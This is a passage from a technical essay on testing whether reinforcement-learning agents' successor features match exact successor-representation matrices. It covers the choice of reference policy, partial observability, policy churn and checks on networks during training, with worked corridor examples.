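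Chua and colleagues plot successor features coloured by location, but these plots cannot distinguish between the two explanations because both predict orderly colours. With a full view of Center-Wall, only the features of Simple SF and the orthogonality agent formed clear clusters. These two agents also had the highest correlations in that setting, which would make sense if the correlation mostly measured how well a network represents location.

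### The missing DQN

Simple SF learns its successor features mainly from the value loss, the same loss that trains a DQN, so a DQN's hidden layers might match the SR equally well. A network that learns accurate values has to represent how far each state is from the goal, and it may represent much of the maze in the process.

Chua and colleagues were well placed to test this by applying the same decoder and correlation to the last hidden layer of a DQN. They had trained DQN agents in the same grids, with the architecture and number of parameters as close as possible to those of Simple SF. The two agents also collected similar rewards on single tasks, so a difference in correlation would not easily be explained by one of them having failed to learn.

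A DQN's hidden layer gives one list of numbers for each state, whereas Simple SF gives one for each action in each state. To make the comparison fair, the researcher could average Simple SF's outputs over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and then compare both networks with the state's SR row.

A researcher could run a related check without a second agent by also scoring Simple SF's hidden layers below ψ against the SR. If the layer just below ψ matched the SR as closely as ψ does, the output layer would not have made the features any more like successor features. The gap in the value loss makes this a real possibility.

 

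### What a partial view hides

With a partial view, the network has to give the same successor features to any states that look identical. In MiniGrid's default view, for example, an agent standing against the outer wall and facing it sees only three tiles on either side, so separate stretches of wall can look identical.

This limits the score of even the best possible network. Suppose the two end cells of the three-cell corridor look the same to the randomly moving agent, again with γ = 0.5. Their exact SR rows are (1.467, 0.4, 0.133) and (0.133, 0.4, 1.467), and the best single prediction for both is the average, (0.8, 0.4, 0.8). Even with the middle cell exactly right, the decoder's mean squared error is at least about 0.20. Predicting the average row for all three cells gives 0.27, so a decoder that uses all the information in the pictures would score only slightly better than one that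 ignores them.

A researcher can compute the corresponding limit for a real grid before training any network:

1. Produce the picture for every state and group the states whose pictures are identical.
2. Replace each state's SR row with the average row of its group.
3. Score these averaged rows against the exact SR with the same measure used for the network.

The result is the lowest squared error any decoder could reach, but it is only a guide to the best possible rank correlation, because the average row does not always give the best ranking.

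Identical pictures do not seem to have been the main obstacle for Simple SF. Its final correlations were 0.32 and 0.34 with a partial view, and 0.33 in both grids with a full view, where every state has its own picture. If hidden information had been limiting the agent, the full view should have helped. Some other limit may apply to all four settings, such as errors in ψ or a method of comparison that gives even correct features a low score. Scoring the exact feature target, M^πΦ, in the same way would distinguish between these two explanations. Simple SF would be close to the best attainable result if the target scored 0.4, but far from it if the target scored 0.9.

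The view affects comparisons between agents. Excluding the pretrained agent, the other five finished between 0.26 and 0.34 with a partial view and between 0.06 and 0.34 with a full view. Even random features score fairly well with a partial view, so it is a weak test of whether a training method works.

### Correlation and reward

With a full view, agents with higher correlations to the SR broadly collected more reward, as would be expected if a closer match to the SR made agents more capable. In Center-Wall, when agents kept their stored experience between tasks, Simple SF collected the most reward and the orthogonality agent came a close second. The orthogonality agent had the highest correlation and Simple SF the second highest. In Inverted-LWalls, the orthogonality agent collected slightly more reward than Simple SF, although its correlation was slightly lower (0.32 against 0.33).

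The pattern is weaker with a partial view. In Inverted-LWalls, Simple SF relearned tasks faster than the other agents and had the highest correlation. In Center-Wall, its rewards were comparable to those of the other agents. The three-loss agent had the highest correlation there, but its training was unstable when Chua and colleagues cleared its stored experience between tasks. They do not say whether the correlations come from runs with this clearing, so the reward curves and the correlations may describe different runs.

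The DQN's result is another reason for caution, because it did about as well as Simple SF in Inverted-LWalls with a full view, without using successor features. An agent in these grids evidently does not need to predict its future state visits accurately to find the goal.

Even a strong relationship between correlation and reward would have more than one explanation. Accurate successor features might help an agent choose good actions. Alternatively, a single problem, such as an encoder that doesn't capture the agent's location, may prevent an agent from learning the task and cause both poor features and poor rewards. Six averages per setting are too few to separate these possibilities. With five seeds for each agent, there are 30 runs per setting, and publishing the correlation and reward for each run would let researchers check whether the two still rise together among runs of the same agent.

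## Whose policy the reference matrix should describe

*Reinforcement Learning* lists dependence on a single policy as one of the SR's two key limitations and plots the SR of one maze under both a random policy and the optimal one. A network tested against an exact SR can pass or fail depending on which policy the researcher used to compute that SR.

Chua and colleagues say only that they built their matrix with "policy π". Since their agents act ε-greedily, π is probably an ε-greedy policy. They also adjusted their correlations for actions that π chooses less often, which would make little sense if π always took the same action in a given state. But they train their network on a target that evaluates the greedy policy, which has a different matrix.

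### Five candidates

The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It is the natural choice when the training target contains a maximum over next actions, as in Simple SF, because the target is then computed as if the agent will act greedily from the next state on. However, its matrix can be awkward to use. In a grid without random slips, a greedy agent follows a single path from each state, so most entries in a row are zero and tie in a rank correlation. Small errors in the values can also trap the agent. If "turn left" has the highest estimated value at all four headings in a cell, the agent spins there forever, and at γ = 0.99 each heading gets an entry of about 25.

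The ε-greedy policy describes what the agent does during training. An engineer who wants to predict the agent's visits, or to check a forecast by watching the agent, needs the matrix for this policy. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the agent departs from its greedy choice about once every 15 steps, or nearly seven times in the hundred steps that a discount of 0.99 mainly covers.

A third candidate is the average policy behind the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which the network learns. In each state, the probability of an action under this policy is the share of recorded visits in which the agent took it. This average can be much more random than the current policy. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues gave their deep networks a buffer of 100,000 steps and lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first 25,000 steps. When the buffer first fills up, the average ε behind its contents is 0.235.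 The replay average is the right reference if the training target uses the next recorded action instead of the best one. It is an artificial policy, though, because the agent wandered early in training and headed for the goal later, and never mixed the two at every step.

The uniform random walk takes every action with equal probability. It depends only on the maze, so one matrix serves for all agents and all checkpoints. It also suits the question that Chua and colleagues ask at the start of their analysis, which is whether their features capture the transition dynamics of the environment. The matrix of a greedy policy contains no information about moves that the policy never makes, whereas every possible move contributes to the random walk's. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows another way to recover the missing moves. If Ψ_a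 is the SR for taking action a first and then following π, and it counts the starting state, then

P_a = (Ψ_a − I)(M^π)⁻¹ / γ

where P_a is the table of moves for action a. Exact forecasts for every first action therefore determine the whole maze, whatever the policy. The formula requires exact forecasts, however, and a correlation of 0.33 is far from that. The main objection to the random walk is that no trained agent behaves like it.

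The optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Like the random walk, it does not depend on the agent, and a fully trained greedy agent should follow it. But using it as the reference would penalise a network for correctly predicting its own agent's mistakes. A task may also have more than one optimal policy. In the six-cell grid, for example, the upper and lower routes are both optimal but have different SR rows.

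### Why the maximum points to the greedy policy

Suppose the right cell of the three-cell corridor holds the reward, so the greedy action is always "right". The agent moves right from the left cell to the middle, then explores by moving back. The replay buffer stores these as two separate steps.

The first record trains the forecast for "right from the left cell". Its target is the reward for arriving in the middle plus the discounted value of the best action there, which is "right", even though the agent went left. The second record trains the forecast for "left from the middle", and its target also uses the value of the best next action. Each output of the network therefore describes an agent that takes one given action and acts greedily from then on.

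Exploration affects which predictions the network is trained on, but not their correct values. A network that has seen few exploratory steps may predict poorly what follows them, but an agent that explored twice as often would learn towards the same values, as long as the greedy actions stayed the same.

For Simple SF, this argument applies to the values but only partly to the successor features, because the value loss constrains ψ only along w. If the network has learned true successor features, they should be those of the greedy policy.

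The policy behind the older SF-TD loss is less clear. Chua and colleagues draw its next action from π in the main text but take the greedy action in the appendix. If π is ε-greedy, these are different losses with different exact answers. The agent that combines all three losses may therefore need a different reference matrix from Simple SF, depending on which version the code uses.

The number of steps in the target also affects which policy the reference matrix should describe. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues trained their own version of Simple SF with a ten-step target, which adds up the rewards from ten recorded steps before taking the maximum. The usual form of this target does not correct for exploration, so its exact solution describes an agent that alternates between one greedy choice and nine steps of the recorded behaviour. For such a network, the replay average is a better reference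 than the greedy policy, even though the formula still contains a maximum.

### The corridor under three policies

The corridor shows how much the choice matters. Let γ = 0.5 again, and let the agent stay in the corridor forever, bumping into the end wall if it keeps going right. With ε = 0.2 and two actions, the ε-greedy agent goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. Each group of three numbers gives the expected discounted visits to the left, middle and right cells:

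| Policy | From the left cell | From the middle cell | From the right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (greedy) | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 1.079, 0.506, 0.414 | 0.056, 1.069, 0.875 | 0.005, 0.097, 1.898 |
| Random walk | 1.467, 0.4, 0.133 | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.133, 0.4, 1.467 |

Starting from the left cell, the ε-greedy agent is expected to make about three times as many visits to the right cell as the random walker. But the cells rank in the same order (left, middle, right) under both policies, so Spearman's correlation can't distinguish the policies on this row. The same is true for the right cell's row. Only the middle cell's row has a different order under each policy, because the random walker is equally likely to end up on either side and the ε-greedy agent is not.

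Comparing the full matrices gives a surprising result. The correlations here are averages over the three rows, and the differences are averages over the nine entries:

| Matrices compared | Rank correlation | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy and always right | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| ε-greedy and random walk | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Always right and random walk | 0.74 | 0.36 |

By rank correlation, the ε-greedy agent is closer to the random walker than to the greedy agent, even though it makes the greedy choice nine times out of ten and its visits are close to the greedy agent's. This is because the greedy rows contain ties, such as the two zeros in the last row, and a little exploration breaks them. A network that predicted a random walk perfectly but had learned nothing about the agent's goal would score 0.96 against the ε-greedy matrix.

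### Testing against several matrices

A high score against one policy's matrix is weak evidence that the learned features reflect that policy if another policy's matrix would give a similar score. One can address this by computing matrices for several policies and focusing on where they differ.

In the corridor, the researcher can check the middle row. In a larger maze, the researcher can pick a state halfway along the agent's route and compare the network's forecasts for two others, one ten moves ahead and one ten moves behind. A random walker in a uniform passage would visit both about equally often, while a greedy agent would visit only the one ahead. Repeating this for many states gives the share of pairs that the network ranks correctly, which should be about half for a network that only represents distance.

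Learned features have no column for each state, so this test needs the estimate M̂ = ΨΦ⁺ or a decoder. The exact feature target allows a more direct comparison. Let ψ_g and ψ_rw be the targets for the greedy policy and the random walk, both computed from the network's own base features and laid out as one long list of numbers over all states and actions. Then

α = (ψ − ψ_rw)·(ψ_g − ψ_rw) / ‖ψ_g − ψ_rw‖²

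measures how far the network's output ψ lies along the line from one to the other. It is 0 for a perfect forecast of the random walk and 1 for a perfect forecast of the greedy policy. With a one-hot code, the ε-greedy matrix in the corridor gives 0.80, so this measure puts it close to the greedy policy, where it belongs. A network can also reach α = 1 with large errors in other directions, so the researcher should report the remaining distance from the line as well.

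For Simple SF with a one-step target, the greedy matrix should be the main reference, with the ε-greedy matrix as a check on actual visits and the random walk as a control. The researcher should set this order before seeing any scores, because picking the best-scoring of the five matrices afterwards would make almost any network look better than it is. If two matrices hardly differ, the test cannot distinguish them, but the choice between them also makes little difference.

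### Ranking agents that behave differently

Comparing agents adds another difficulty, because each agent has its own policy and therefore its own correct matrix. For example, three agents in the corridor might have networks that all contain the same simple code for position, in which similarity falls with distance regardless of policy. The first agent moves at random, the second is ε-greedy and the third always goes right. If a researcher ranks the cells by similarity and scores each network against its own agent's matrix, the results are 1, 0.96 and 0.74. The random agent scores highest, even though it has learned nothing about the task and its features are identical to the others'.

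Using one matrix for all the agents does not solve the problem, because a network that correctly predicts its own agent's unusual route would lose points for not predicting another agent's. Chua and colleagues write that the same π generated the matrix and supplied the weights for adjusting the correlations, but they do not say whether each of the six agents had its own π. If each did, they scored the agents against up to six reference matrices, some harder to match than others. If they used one π for all six, they scored most of the agents against another agent's behaviour.

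The researcher can avoid this by giving each agent its own scale. To do so, the researcher scores a position code and the exact feature target against the agent's own matrix, and reports where the network's score falls between the two. In the example above, all three networks would score at the bottom of their scales, as they should.

The other way is to remove the difference in behaviour by having all the networks learn successor features for the same fixed policy from the same recorded steps, using that policy's next action in the target instead of the maximum. A single matrix is then correct for all of them. This tests how well each method learns successor features, but not how the agents normally run, since none of them chooses its own actions.

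### How neuroscientists chose

Neuroscientists faced the same choice when they used the SR to model the brain. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) propose that each place cell, a neuron that fires when the animal is in a particular location, encodes one column of the SR. The cell's firing rate would then show how much the animal expects to visit that location from its current one. In most of their simulations they computed the matrix exactly, and they chose the policy to suit the experiment.

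For tasks with rewards or punishments, they calculated optimal values and gave the simulated animal a softened version of the best policy, which sometimes chooses a worse action. For a ring-shaped maze, they set the probability of moving in one direction to zero and let the animal linger near the reward. For grid cells, which are neurons that fire in a regular spatial pattern, they used a random walk, reasoning that it assumes the least about behaviour.

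The directional policies matter to Stachenfeld and colleagues' argument. When rats run repeatedly one way along a track, the region in which a place cell fires stretches backwards, against the direction of travel. The corridor's middle column has the same shape under the always-right policy, where its entries are 0.5, 1 and 0. A cell encoding the middle would therefore start firing before the animal arrived and stop once it had passed. Under the random walk the entries are 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, which are symmetric. Stachenfeld and colleagues compared the SR with two models based only on distance, one of which took account of walls, and neither could produce the skew.

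The match is incomplete because their model predicts larger firing regions near a reward, but in the ring-maze experiment the regions were about the same size everywhere. They also point out that their SR reflects the policy the animal has experienced, so after a reward moves, the values computed from the SR are at first those of the old policy. In simulations with a branching maze, an SR learned under a more random policy adapted better to a very different goal but gave less of an advantage when the new goal was close to the old one.

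### An agent with two policies

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues make this choice part of their agent's design. Their method, Spectral-SF, uses a reference policy for all its calculations and a separate acting policy to choose actions. The reference policy can be any fixed policy, and the main experiments use the uniform random walk.

The base features are eigenvectors of the reference policy's transition matrix over state-action pairs, so each successor feature is its base feature divided by 1 − γλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The agent learns only w, uses it to compute the random walk's action values, and takes the action with the highest value.

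These values are far too low for an agent that heads straight for the goal, but the agent can still use them to choose the right action. Suppose reaching the right cell of the corridor gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.5, the random walk's value is about 0.18 in the left cell and 0.55 in the middle, compared with 0.5 and 1 for the best policy. Under the random walk's values, going right is still the better action in both cells.

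Côté-Gauthier and colleagues prove that this works for any single positive reward, provided that moves have fixed outcomes, the values are exact and the random walk can reach the goal. The random walk's value V(s) is an average over actions, so the best action must be worth at least V(s). If that action does not reach the goal, it leads to a state s′ with γV(s′) ≥ V(s), so the value grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with each such step. Values have an upper limit, so the agent must eventually reach the goal.

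A researcher who scored Spectral-SF against the matrix of its acting policy would mark correct features as wrong, because the agent walks to the goal but its successor features are meant to describe a random walk. Strictly, they describe a slightly different walk, which follows each link between state-action pairs forwards or backwards with equal probability, because the method averages the transition matrix with its transpose.

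#### Random-walk weights or experience weights

One version of the agent, Online Spectral-SF, builds its transition matrix from its own experience, so we can directly compare two reference policies. With binary weights, the agent records only whether it has ever seen each transition. Once it has seen them all, the matrix describes the random walk, except near the goal. With count weights, the agent records how often each transition happened, so the matrix describes its exploration policy averaged over training.

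The agent collected more reward with binary weights than with count-based weights, over five runs each. It acts greedily for most of training, so its counts concentrate on the routes to the goals it has had so far, and the resulting features depend on how it happened to explore. The result supports using the random walk to choose actions when goals change, but it is not evidence that a network trained in another way has learned the random walk's SR.

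#### Results against Simple SF

The experiment used the Inverted-LWalls maze with four compass moves and random starting cells. The goal alternated between two places every 250,000 steps for a million steps. Both versions of Spectral-SF nearly reached the maximum return early in the first task and stayed there, with brief dips when the goal moved. Simple SF and DQN learned the first goal but lost most of their return at each change.

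Côté-Gauthier and colleagues attribute Spectral-SF's slight shortfall from the maximum to the averaged walk, to keeping only 128 of 336 eigenvectors, and to errors in w while the agent learns it. The random walk was not the cause, because acting greedily on its exact values finds a shortest path from every cell to both goals.

They also warn against treating the result as a fair comparison. The offline version receives the same pictures as Simple SF, but its features come from a million steps of random walking before training starts, and its encoder is pretrained on pictures of every cell. The online version has no such preparation, but it receives the number of its cell instead of a picture. Simple SF and DQN must learn everything from the pictures they encounter.

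Some of Simple SF's slow adaptation could also come from the difference in settings. Spectral-SF updated w after every step with a learning rate of 0.003, while Simple SF updated it every 16 steps with a rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate that Chua and colleagues list for their own grids. The experiment measured only return, so it doesn't show how closely Simple SF's features matched any SR.

#### The lava corridor

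The guarantee fails when a task has both rewards and penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that can reach cheese only through a narrow corridor with lava on both sides. The cheese is worth 1 and the lava −1. The best policy is to walk straight through, but a random walker would almost certainly step into the lava. Even in the last cell before the cheese, it has a 1/4 chance of reaching the cheese and a 1/2 chance of hitting the lava, so the cell is worth −0.25 or less. An agent that acts on these values avoids the corridor and never gets the cheese.

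The researchers removed the lava tiles from their maze for this reason. The guarantee would also not cover the 3D maze of Chua and colleagues, which has one box worth +1 and another worth −1.

### One matrix for each task vector

Spectral-SF keeps one reference policy for all tasks, whereas the network of Chua and colleagues is meant to cover many policies at once. It builds on universal successor features, in which the task vector also determines which policy the network forecasts, namely the greedy policy for the rewards the vector specifies.

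Each task vector w therefore has its own matrix. To test the network at a given w, the researcher computes the matrix for the greedy policy under that w. In the corridor, the row for the left cell should be (1, 0.5, 0.5) when w rewards the right cell and (2, 0, 0) when w rewards the left cell, so a network that ignored its task input would get at least one of them wrong.

Universal successor features also allow a simple check that needs no reference matrix. Doubling w doubles all the rewards but does not change the best policy, so ψ(s, a, w) and ψ(s, a, 2w) should be equal wherever that policy is unique. A large difference would mean that the network's forecast depends on the size of the rewards. A network trained on only a few task vectors may well fail this check, since it has not been trained on rescaled versions of them.

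### Maps that survive a change of goal

Another response is to replace the SR with something that depends less on the current policy. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) argue that a stored SR helps with a new goal only if the new best policy resembles the old one. Instead, they propose the default representation, which describes the maze under a fixed default policy, usually a random walk, and can still be used to find good policies for new goals.

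The method changes the problem that the agent solves. Besides collecting rewards, the agent pays a control cost that grows as its policy departs from the default. The best values then follow from a matrix calculation instead of a long search. In the notation of *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the default representation is

Z = (R⁻¹ − P)⁻¹

where P is the default policy's transition matrix and R is a diagonal matrix with entries e^{r(s)/λ}. The number λ sets how expensive control is. If every step has the same cost c, then R is g times the identity, with g = e^{−c/λ}, and the formula becomes g(I − gP)⁻¹. This is the default policy's SR with g in place of γ, multiplied by g. The default representation of a maze with equal step costs is therefore a rescaled random-walk SR, and the difference lies in how the agent uses it.

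Suppose the corridor has g = 0.5 and a goal on the right that ends the episode. The agent weights each move by its default probability and by the exponential of the value of the state it leads to. It therefore goes right with probability 0.75 from the left cell and 0.92 from the middle. Both probabilities approach 1 as λ decreases.

Piray and Daw tested the method on a tree of choices seven levels deep, with random costs between 0 and 10 at each state. Over 100 simulations, the method came close to the lowest possible cost. One benchmark was an agent equivalent to the SR of a random walk.

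The exponential would also help the mouse. At λ = 0.1, the cheese counts as e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the lava as e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The lava can no longer outweigh the cheese, so with no step costs and a corridor of five cells, the mouse would almost always cross. This follows from the formula, not from a published experiment.

The drawback is a bias towards the default policy. In one example from Piray and Daw, the agent picks the better of two options with probability 0.73, although always picking it would earn more. The method also needs to separate terminal states from all others. Another drawback for testing networks is that Z does not describe where the agent will go, and a network trained on ordinary values would not be expected to match it. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a TD method for learning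 the default representation and extend it to features, so a researcher could train a network on these default features and compare it with the exact Z.

Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, keep all the policies instead of choosing one. A successor feature set contains one matrix of successor features for every possible policy, including random mixtures. From any state, the set gives the full range of futures the agent could bring about. In a 3 × 3 grid with two features, for example, the range from one cell is a pentagon, and each corner belongs to a policy that is best for some reward. The agent can find the best policy for a new reward directly from the set. But the method needs an accurate model of the environment, and the set quickly becomes too complicated to compute. Brantley and colleagues say their program does not scale to large or unknown environments.

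A researcher can check a network's forecasts without computing the whole set of successor features that policies can produce. For any weights u, no policy can make ψ·u larger than the best value attainable when the reward is φ·u, and ordinary planning finds that value. From the left cell of the corridor, an agent maximizes its discounted visits to the right cell by reaching it in two steps and staying there, which gives 0.5 visits. A network that forecast 0.8 visits would be wrong under every policy. Repeating the check with a few hundred random choices of u would expose forecasts that no policy could produce, before anyone has to choose a reference policy. Passing the check proves little, since the forecasts for the always-right, ε-greedy and random-walk policies all pass.

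## How a changing policy moves the target during training

If the reference is the greedy or ε-greedy policy, the exact SR matrix changes during training because the policy's actions change. When a network's successor features disagree with this matrix, the network may never have learned to predict accurately, or its predictions may still reflect an earlier policy. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to know how much the matrix changes when the policy changes and how quickly the network can adapt.

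### How far the matrix moves

Let P and M be the transition matrix and SR of the old policy, and P′ and M′ those of the new one. Since M is the inverse of I − γP and M′ is the inverse of I − γP′,

M′ − M = M′[(I − γP) − (I − γP′)]M

The two identity matrices in the brackets cancel, which leaves

M′ − M = γM′(P′ − P)M

On the right-hand side, M′ gives how often the new policy visits each state, P′ − P is the difference in where the agent goes next, and M gives the visits that would follow from there under the old policy. Changing the action in a state therefore has little effect if the agent rarely reaches that state, or if the old and new actions lead to similar futures.

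The identity also limits the size of the change. With size measured as before, by the largest row sum ignoring minus signs, M and M′ are each at most 1/(1 − γ), so

size of (M′ − M) ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × size of (P′ − P)

The multiplier is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but an agent can come close to it. Suppose an agent stays in one cell forever because its greedy action runs into a wall. At γ = 0.99, that cell's row has an entry of 100 for the cell itself. If the agent instead leaves for good with probability 0.001 at each step, that entry falls to about 91, and the other nine visits move to other cells. The row changes by 18 in total, close to the limit of 0.002 × 9,900 = 19.8.

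The limit is useless for larger changes. Each row of M and M′ sums to at most 100 at this discount, so a row can change by at most 200. But if the greedy action in one state switches to one that leads to a different next state, a row of P changes by 2, and the formula gives a limit of 19,800.

### When one action changes

If the policy changes in a single state x, the researcher can update the matrix without inverting it again. Let p and p′ be the old and new rows of P for state x, and let r = (p′ − p)M. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result for inverse matrices, then gives

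M′(s, s′) = M(s, s′) + γ · M(s, x) · r(s′) / (1 − γr(x))

This is a rank-one update, so every row changes by a multiple of the same list of numbers, r. The multiple depends on how often the agent visited x from that row's starting state under the old policy.

Take the corridor agent that always goes right and stays at the right-hand wall, with γ = 0.5. An update makes it go left from the middle cell. Then r is the old left row minus the old right row, (1, 0.5, −1.5), and the matrix changes as follows:

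| Start | Old row | New row |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.333, 0.667, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667, 1.333, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

The agent now walks back and forth between the left and middle cells and never reaches the right one. The old and new matrices differ by 0.33 per entry on average, almost as much as the always-right and random-walk matrices do (0.36). Just after the change, a network that predicted the old policy perfectly would have nearly as much error as one that had learned a random walk instead of the agent's policy.

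The effect is larger at a doorway. Suppose a greedy agent must pass through a gap in a wall to reach the goal, and an update changes its action when facing the gap from "move forward" to "turn left". The agent then faces the wall, where its best action is still "turn right", so it turns back and forth and never gets through. At γ = 0.99, the gap-facing state's entry in its own row rises from 1 to about 50. The row for a starting state k steps earlier changes by γ^k times as much. At twenty steps, the change is still 82 per cent as large for γ = 0.99, but only about a millionth as large for γ = 0.5. Rows for states beyond the gap do not change. Exploration reduces the effect, because an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 still moves forward about one time in 30 when it faces the gap.

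Many learning algorithms limit how much each update can change the policy, usually measuring the change as an average over the states the agent visits. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the important quantity is the change in the agent's discounted visits. The doorway supports their point, since changing the policy in that one state, out of hundreds, redirects every route through it.

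### What changes the policy

The most predictable cause is the exploration schedule. With three actions, lowering ε by 0.001 changes each row of P by at most about 0.0013, so P changes gradually, although the total change from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 is large.

Before the agent finds any reward, a value table that starts at zero has exact ties, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines the policy. If the program draws a new random action at every step, the agent follows a random walk. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) instead uses one random choice among the tied actions in each state, made independently of the other states, and the agent repeats that action until the next policy update. A program that takes the first of several equal actions might make the agent turn left at every step. These three policies have very different SRs, even though none of the agents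 has learned anything about reward. A network seldom produces exact ties, so its random starting weights determine the greedy action, and almost any update can change it.

Ties can also matter late in training. In the six-cell grid, switching from the upper route to the lower one doesn't change the reward for an agent in A, but it moves 0.729 discounted visits from B to F. If the policy kept switching, the reward curve would stay flat while the reference matrix changed each time.

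Moving a wall changes P at once, even if the agent's action probabilities stay the same, but a new goal changes P only once the agent acts differently. The exception is when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the goal's row of P then changes too. In the network of Chua and colleagues, changing the task vector w can switch the greedy action in many states at once, before the successor branch has learned anything about the new task.

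### Policy churn

Ordinary value updates also change the policy, and much faster than many researchers expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari games and measured the share of states, drawn from each agent's stored experience, in which a single update changed the greedy action. The average was about 9 per cent for DoubleDQN, a common variant of DQN, and about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of this size would take, the median answer was 1,000. At roughly 10 per cent per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in each state about a million times on average.

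The switching continued after the agents had stopped improving. In the game Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal, the rate was still about 5 per cent per update. Schaul and colleagues suggest that many of the switches are between policies of equal value, like the two routes in the six-cell grid.

They also tested several explanations for the churn. It remained high when they continued training on data from a fixed policy, and when they replaced the moving targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply only when they made the trainable part of the network linear. They concluded that the likely cause is the combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which learning about one state changes the outputs for all the others. The policy changes far less in planning methods that use an exact table. In Catch, a small game with a known transition matrix, exact value iteration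 reached the optimal policy with a total policy change of only 0.09, equivalent to 9 per cent of states switching actions once.

Churn was also higher where the best action was only slightly better than the next best. Such small differences are common in gridworlds with a high discount factor. At γ = 0.99, an agent that makes an unnecessary turn and then turns back reaches the goal two steps late, which reduces the value by only about 2 per cent. A small error in the network's values could therefore make the unnecessary turn look best.

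Later work extended the finding to other algorithms. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe a cycle in which changes in a network's values switch its actions, and the switched actions then distort later updates. They reduced this by penalising changes in the network's outputs for a separate batch of examples, which also improved learning in several benchmarks. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) attributes an agent's collapse in performance in a four-room maze partly to the same kind of churn. The agent used PPO, which trains a policy directly.

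None of these experiments measured churn in a successor-feature agent in a gridworld, so the Atari rates are only a guide. If the 9 per cent rate held in the 336-state maze, one update would switch the greedy action in about 30 states. A researcher can measure the rate by running the network on every state before and after an update. Recording the change in M is also useful, because 30 switches in dead ends may matter less than one at a doorway.

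### Why the network lags

Even if the policy changed once and then stayed fixed, the network would need time to adjust, partly because training uses a target network, a slower-changing copy that supplies the next forecast. In Simple SF, this copy also supplies the values that determine the best next action, so the target partly reflects an older greedy policy. Schaul and colleagues studied a DoubleDQN agent that refreshed its copy every 120,000 frames and updated its network every 16 frames, so the copy could be 7,500 updates old.

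With one-step targets, each new copy can pass a change back by only one step, unless the network generalises it to earlier states. The forecast for a state 20 steps before the doorway would therefore reflect the changed action only after about 20 new copies, or 150,000 updates at the DoubleDQN settings.

Old replay data can add to the delay. When only the goal moves, the stored steps still correctly show where each action leads, although the agent may have few examples from its new route. When a wall moves, some stored steps are out of date. For example, an agent with a partial view may walk towards a wall whose gap has closed. Until that part of the wall comes into view, the images are the same in both tasks. The next image shows a gap in the old data and a solid wall in the new data, so the network learns a mixture of the two outcomes. Clearing the stored steps between tasks, as Chua and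 colleagues did in some runs, avoids this. They also list the task vector w as part of each stored step, so some updates may train forecasts for an earlier w.

The base features are changing too. If Φ and Φ′ are the old and new base features, the exact feature target changes by

M′Φ′ − MΦ = (M′ − M)Φ′ + M(Φ′ − Φ)

The first term comes from the change in the agent's movement and the second from the change in features. At γ = 0.99, adding 0.01 to one base feature in every state raises its exact successor feature by 1 if the episode never ends, even when the policy stays the same. A researcher with two saved checkpoints can compute both terms and see which moves the target more.

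### Testing against a moving target

The simplest test uses one final checkpoint and its matrix, as the published comparison appears to have done. A researcher can also compute a fresh matrix at every checkpoint, compare each network with matrices from earlier checkpoints, or freeze the policy and let the successor features go on training. Different faults should produce different patterns of error against the exact feature target:

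| Network | Fresh matrix at every checkpoint | Earlier matrices | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but late | Error rises after each change, then falls | Lowest error for a matrix from some time ago | Error falls close to zero |
| Correct only along w | Error stays large | Error is large at every delay | Error falls along w but not at right angles to it |
| No longer able to learn | Error grows as the policy moves away | Lowest error for a much older matrix | Error stays large, but a new network does better |

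All three networks could have the same error at a single final checkpoint. The score could also depend on which update the researcher happened to save. Saving and scoring 20 consecutive updates would show how much of the result is due to churn.

#### A fresh matrix at every checkpoint

Lee (2021), in *Tuning the Weights*, followed learned SR matrices through training, in corridors of 3 to 100 cells. Each agent started at the left end and received a reward of 1 at the right end, with γ = 0.95. Lee compared an agent that learned the SR as a table with five that learned successor features through a single matrix of weights. The weights started as the identity matrix, as zeros, or as small random numbers from one of three distributions. The chance of a random action in episode k was

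ε = 0.9 × 0.95^k + 0.1

which is about 0.17 by episode 50 and 0.105 by episode 100.

Lee looked at how strongly agents predicted a visit to the 50th cell from each cell in the 100-cell corridor. Early in training, the predictions were symmetrical, as for a random walk. Later, they were higher from cells before the 50th than from cells after it, as for an agent that walks to the right. Agents with random starting weights had made this change by episode 50, while the others' predictions were still symmetrical at episode 100.

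The agents behaved differently, as well as seeming to learn to forecast at different speeds. Those with random weights were taking nearly the shortest route within about ten episodes, whereas the others needed hundreds. A symmetrical forecast may have been roughly correct for an agent that was still wandering. Lee compared the learned matrices with one another and the learned values with the optimal ones, but did not compare the matrices with the exact SR of each agent's current policy. That comparison would show whether the slower agents were forecasting badly or correctly forecasting poor behaviour. It would take little computation, since each matrix has only 10,000 entries and the one-hot inputs make a direct comparison possible.

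#### Earlier and averaged matrices

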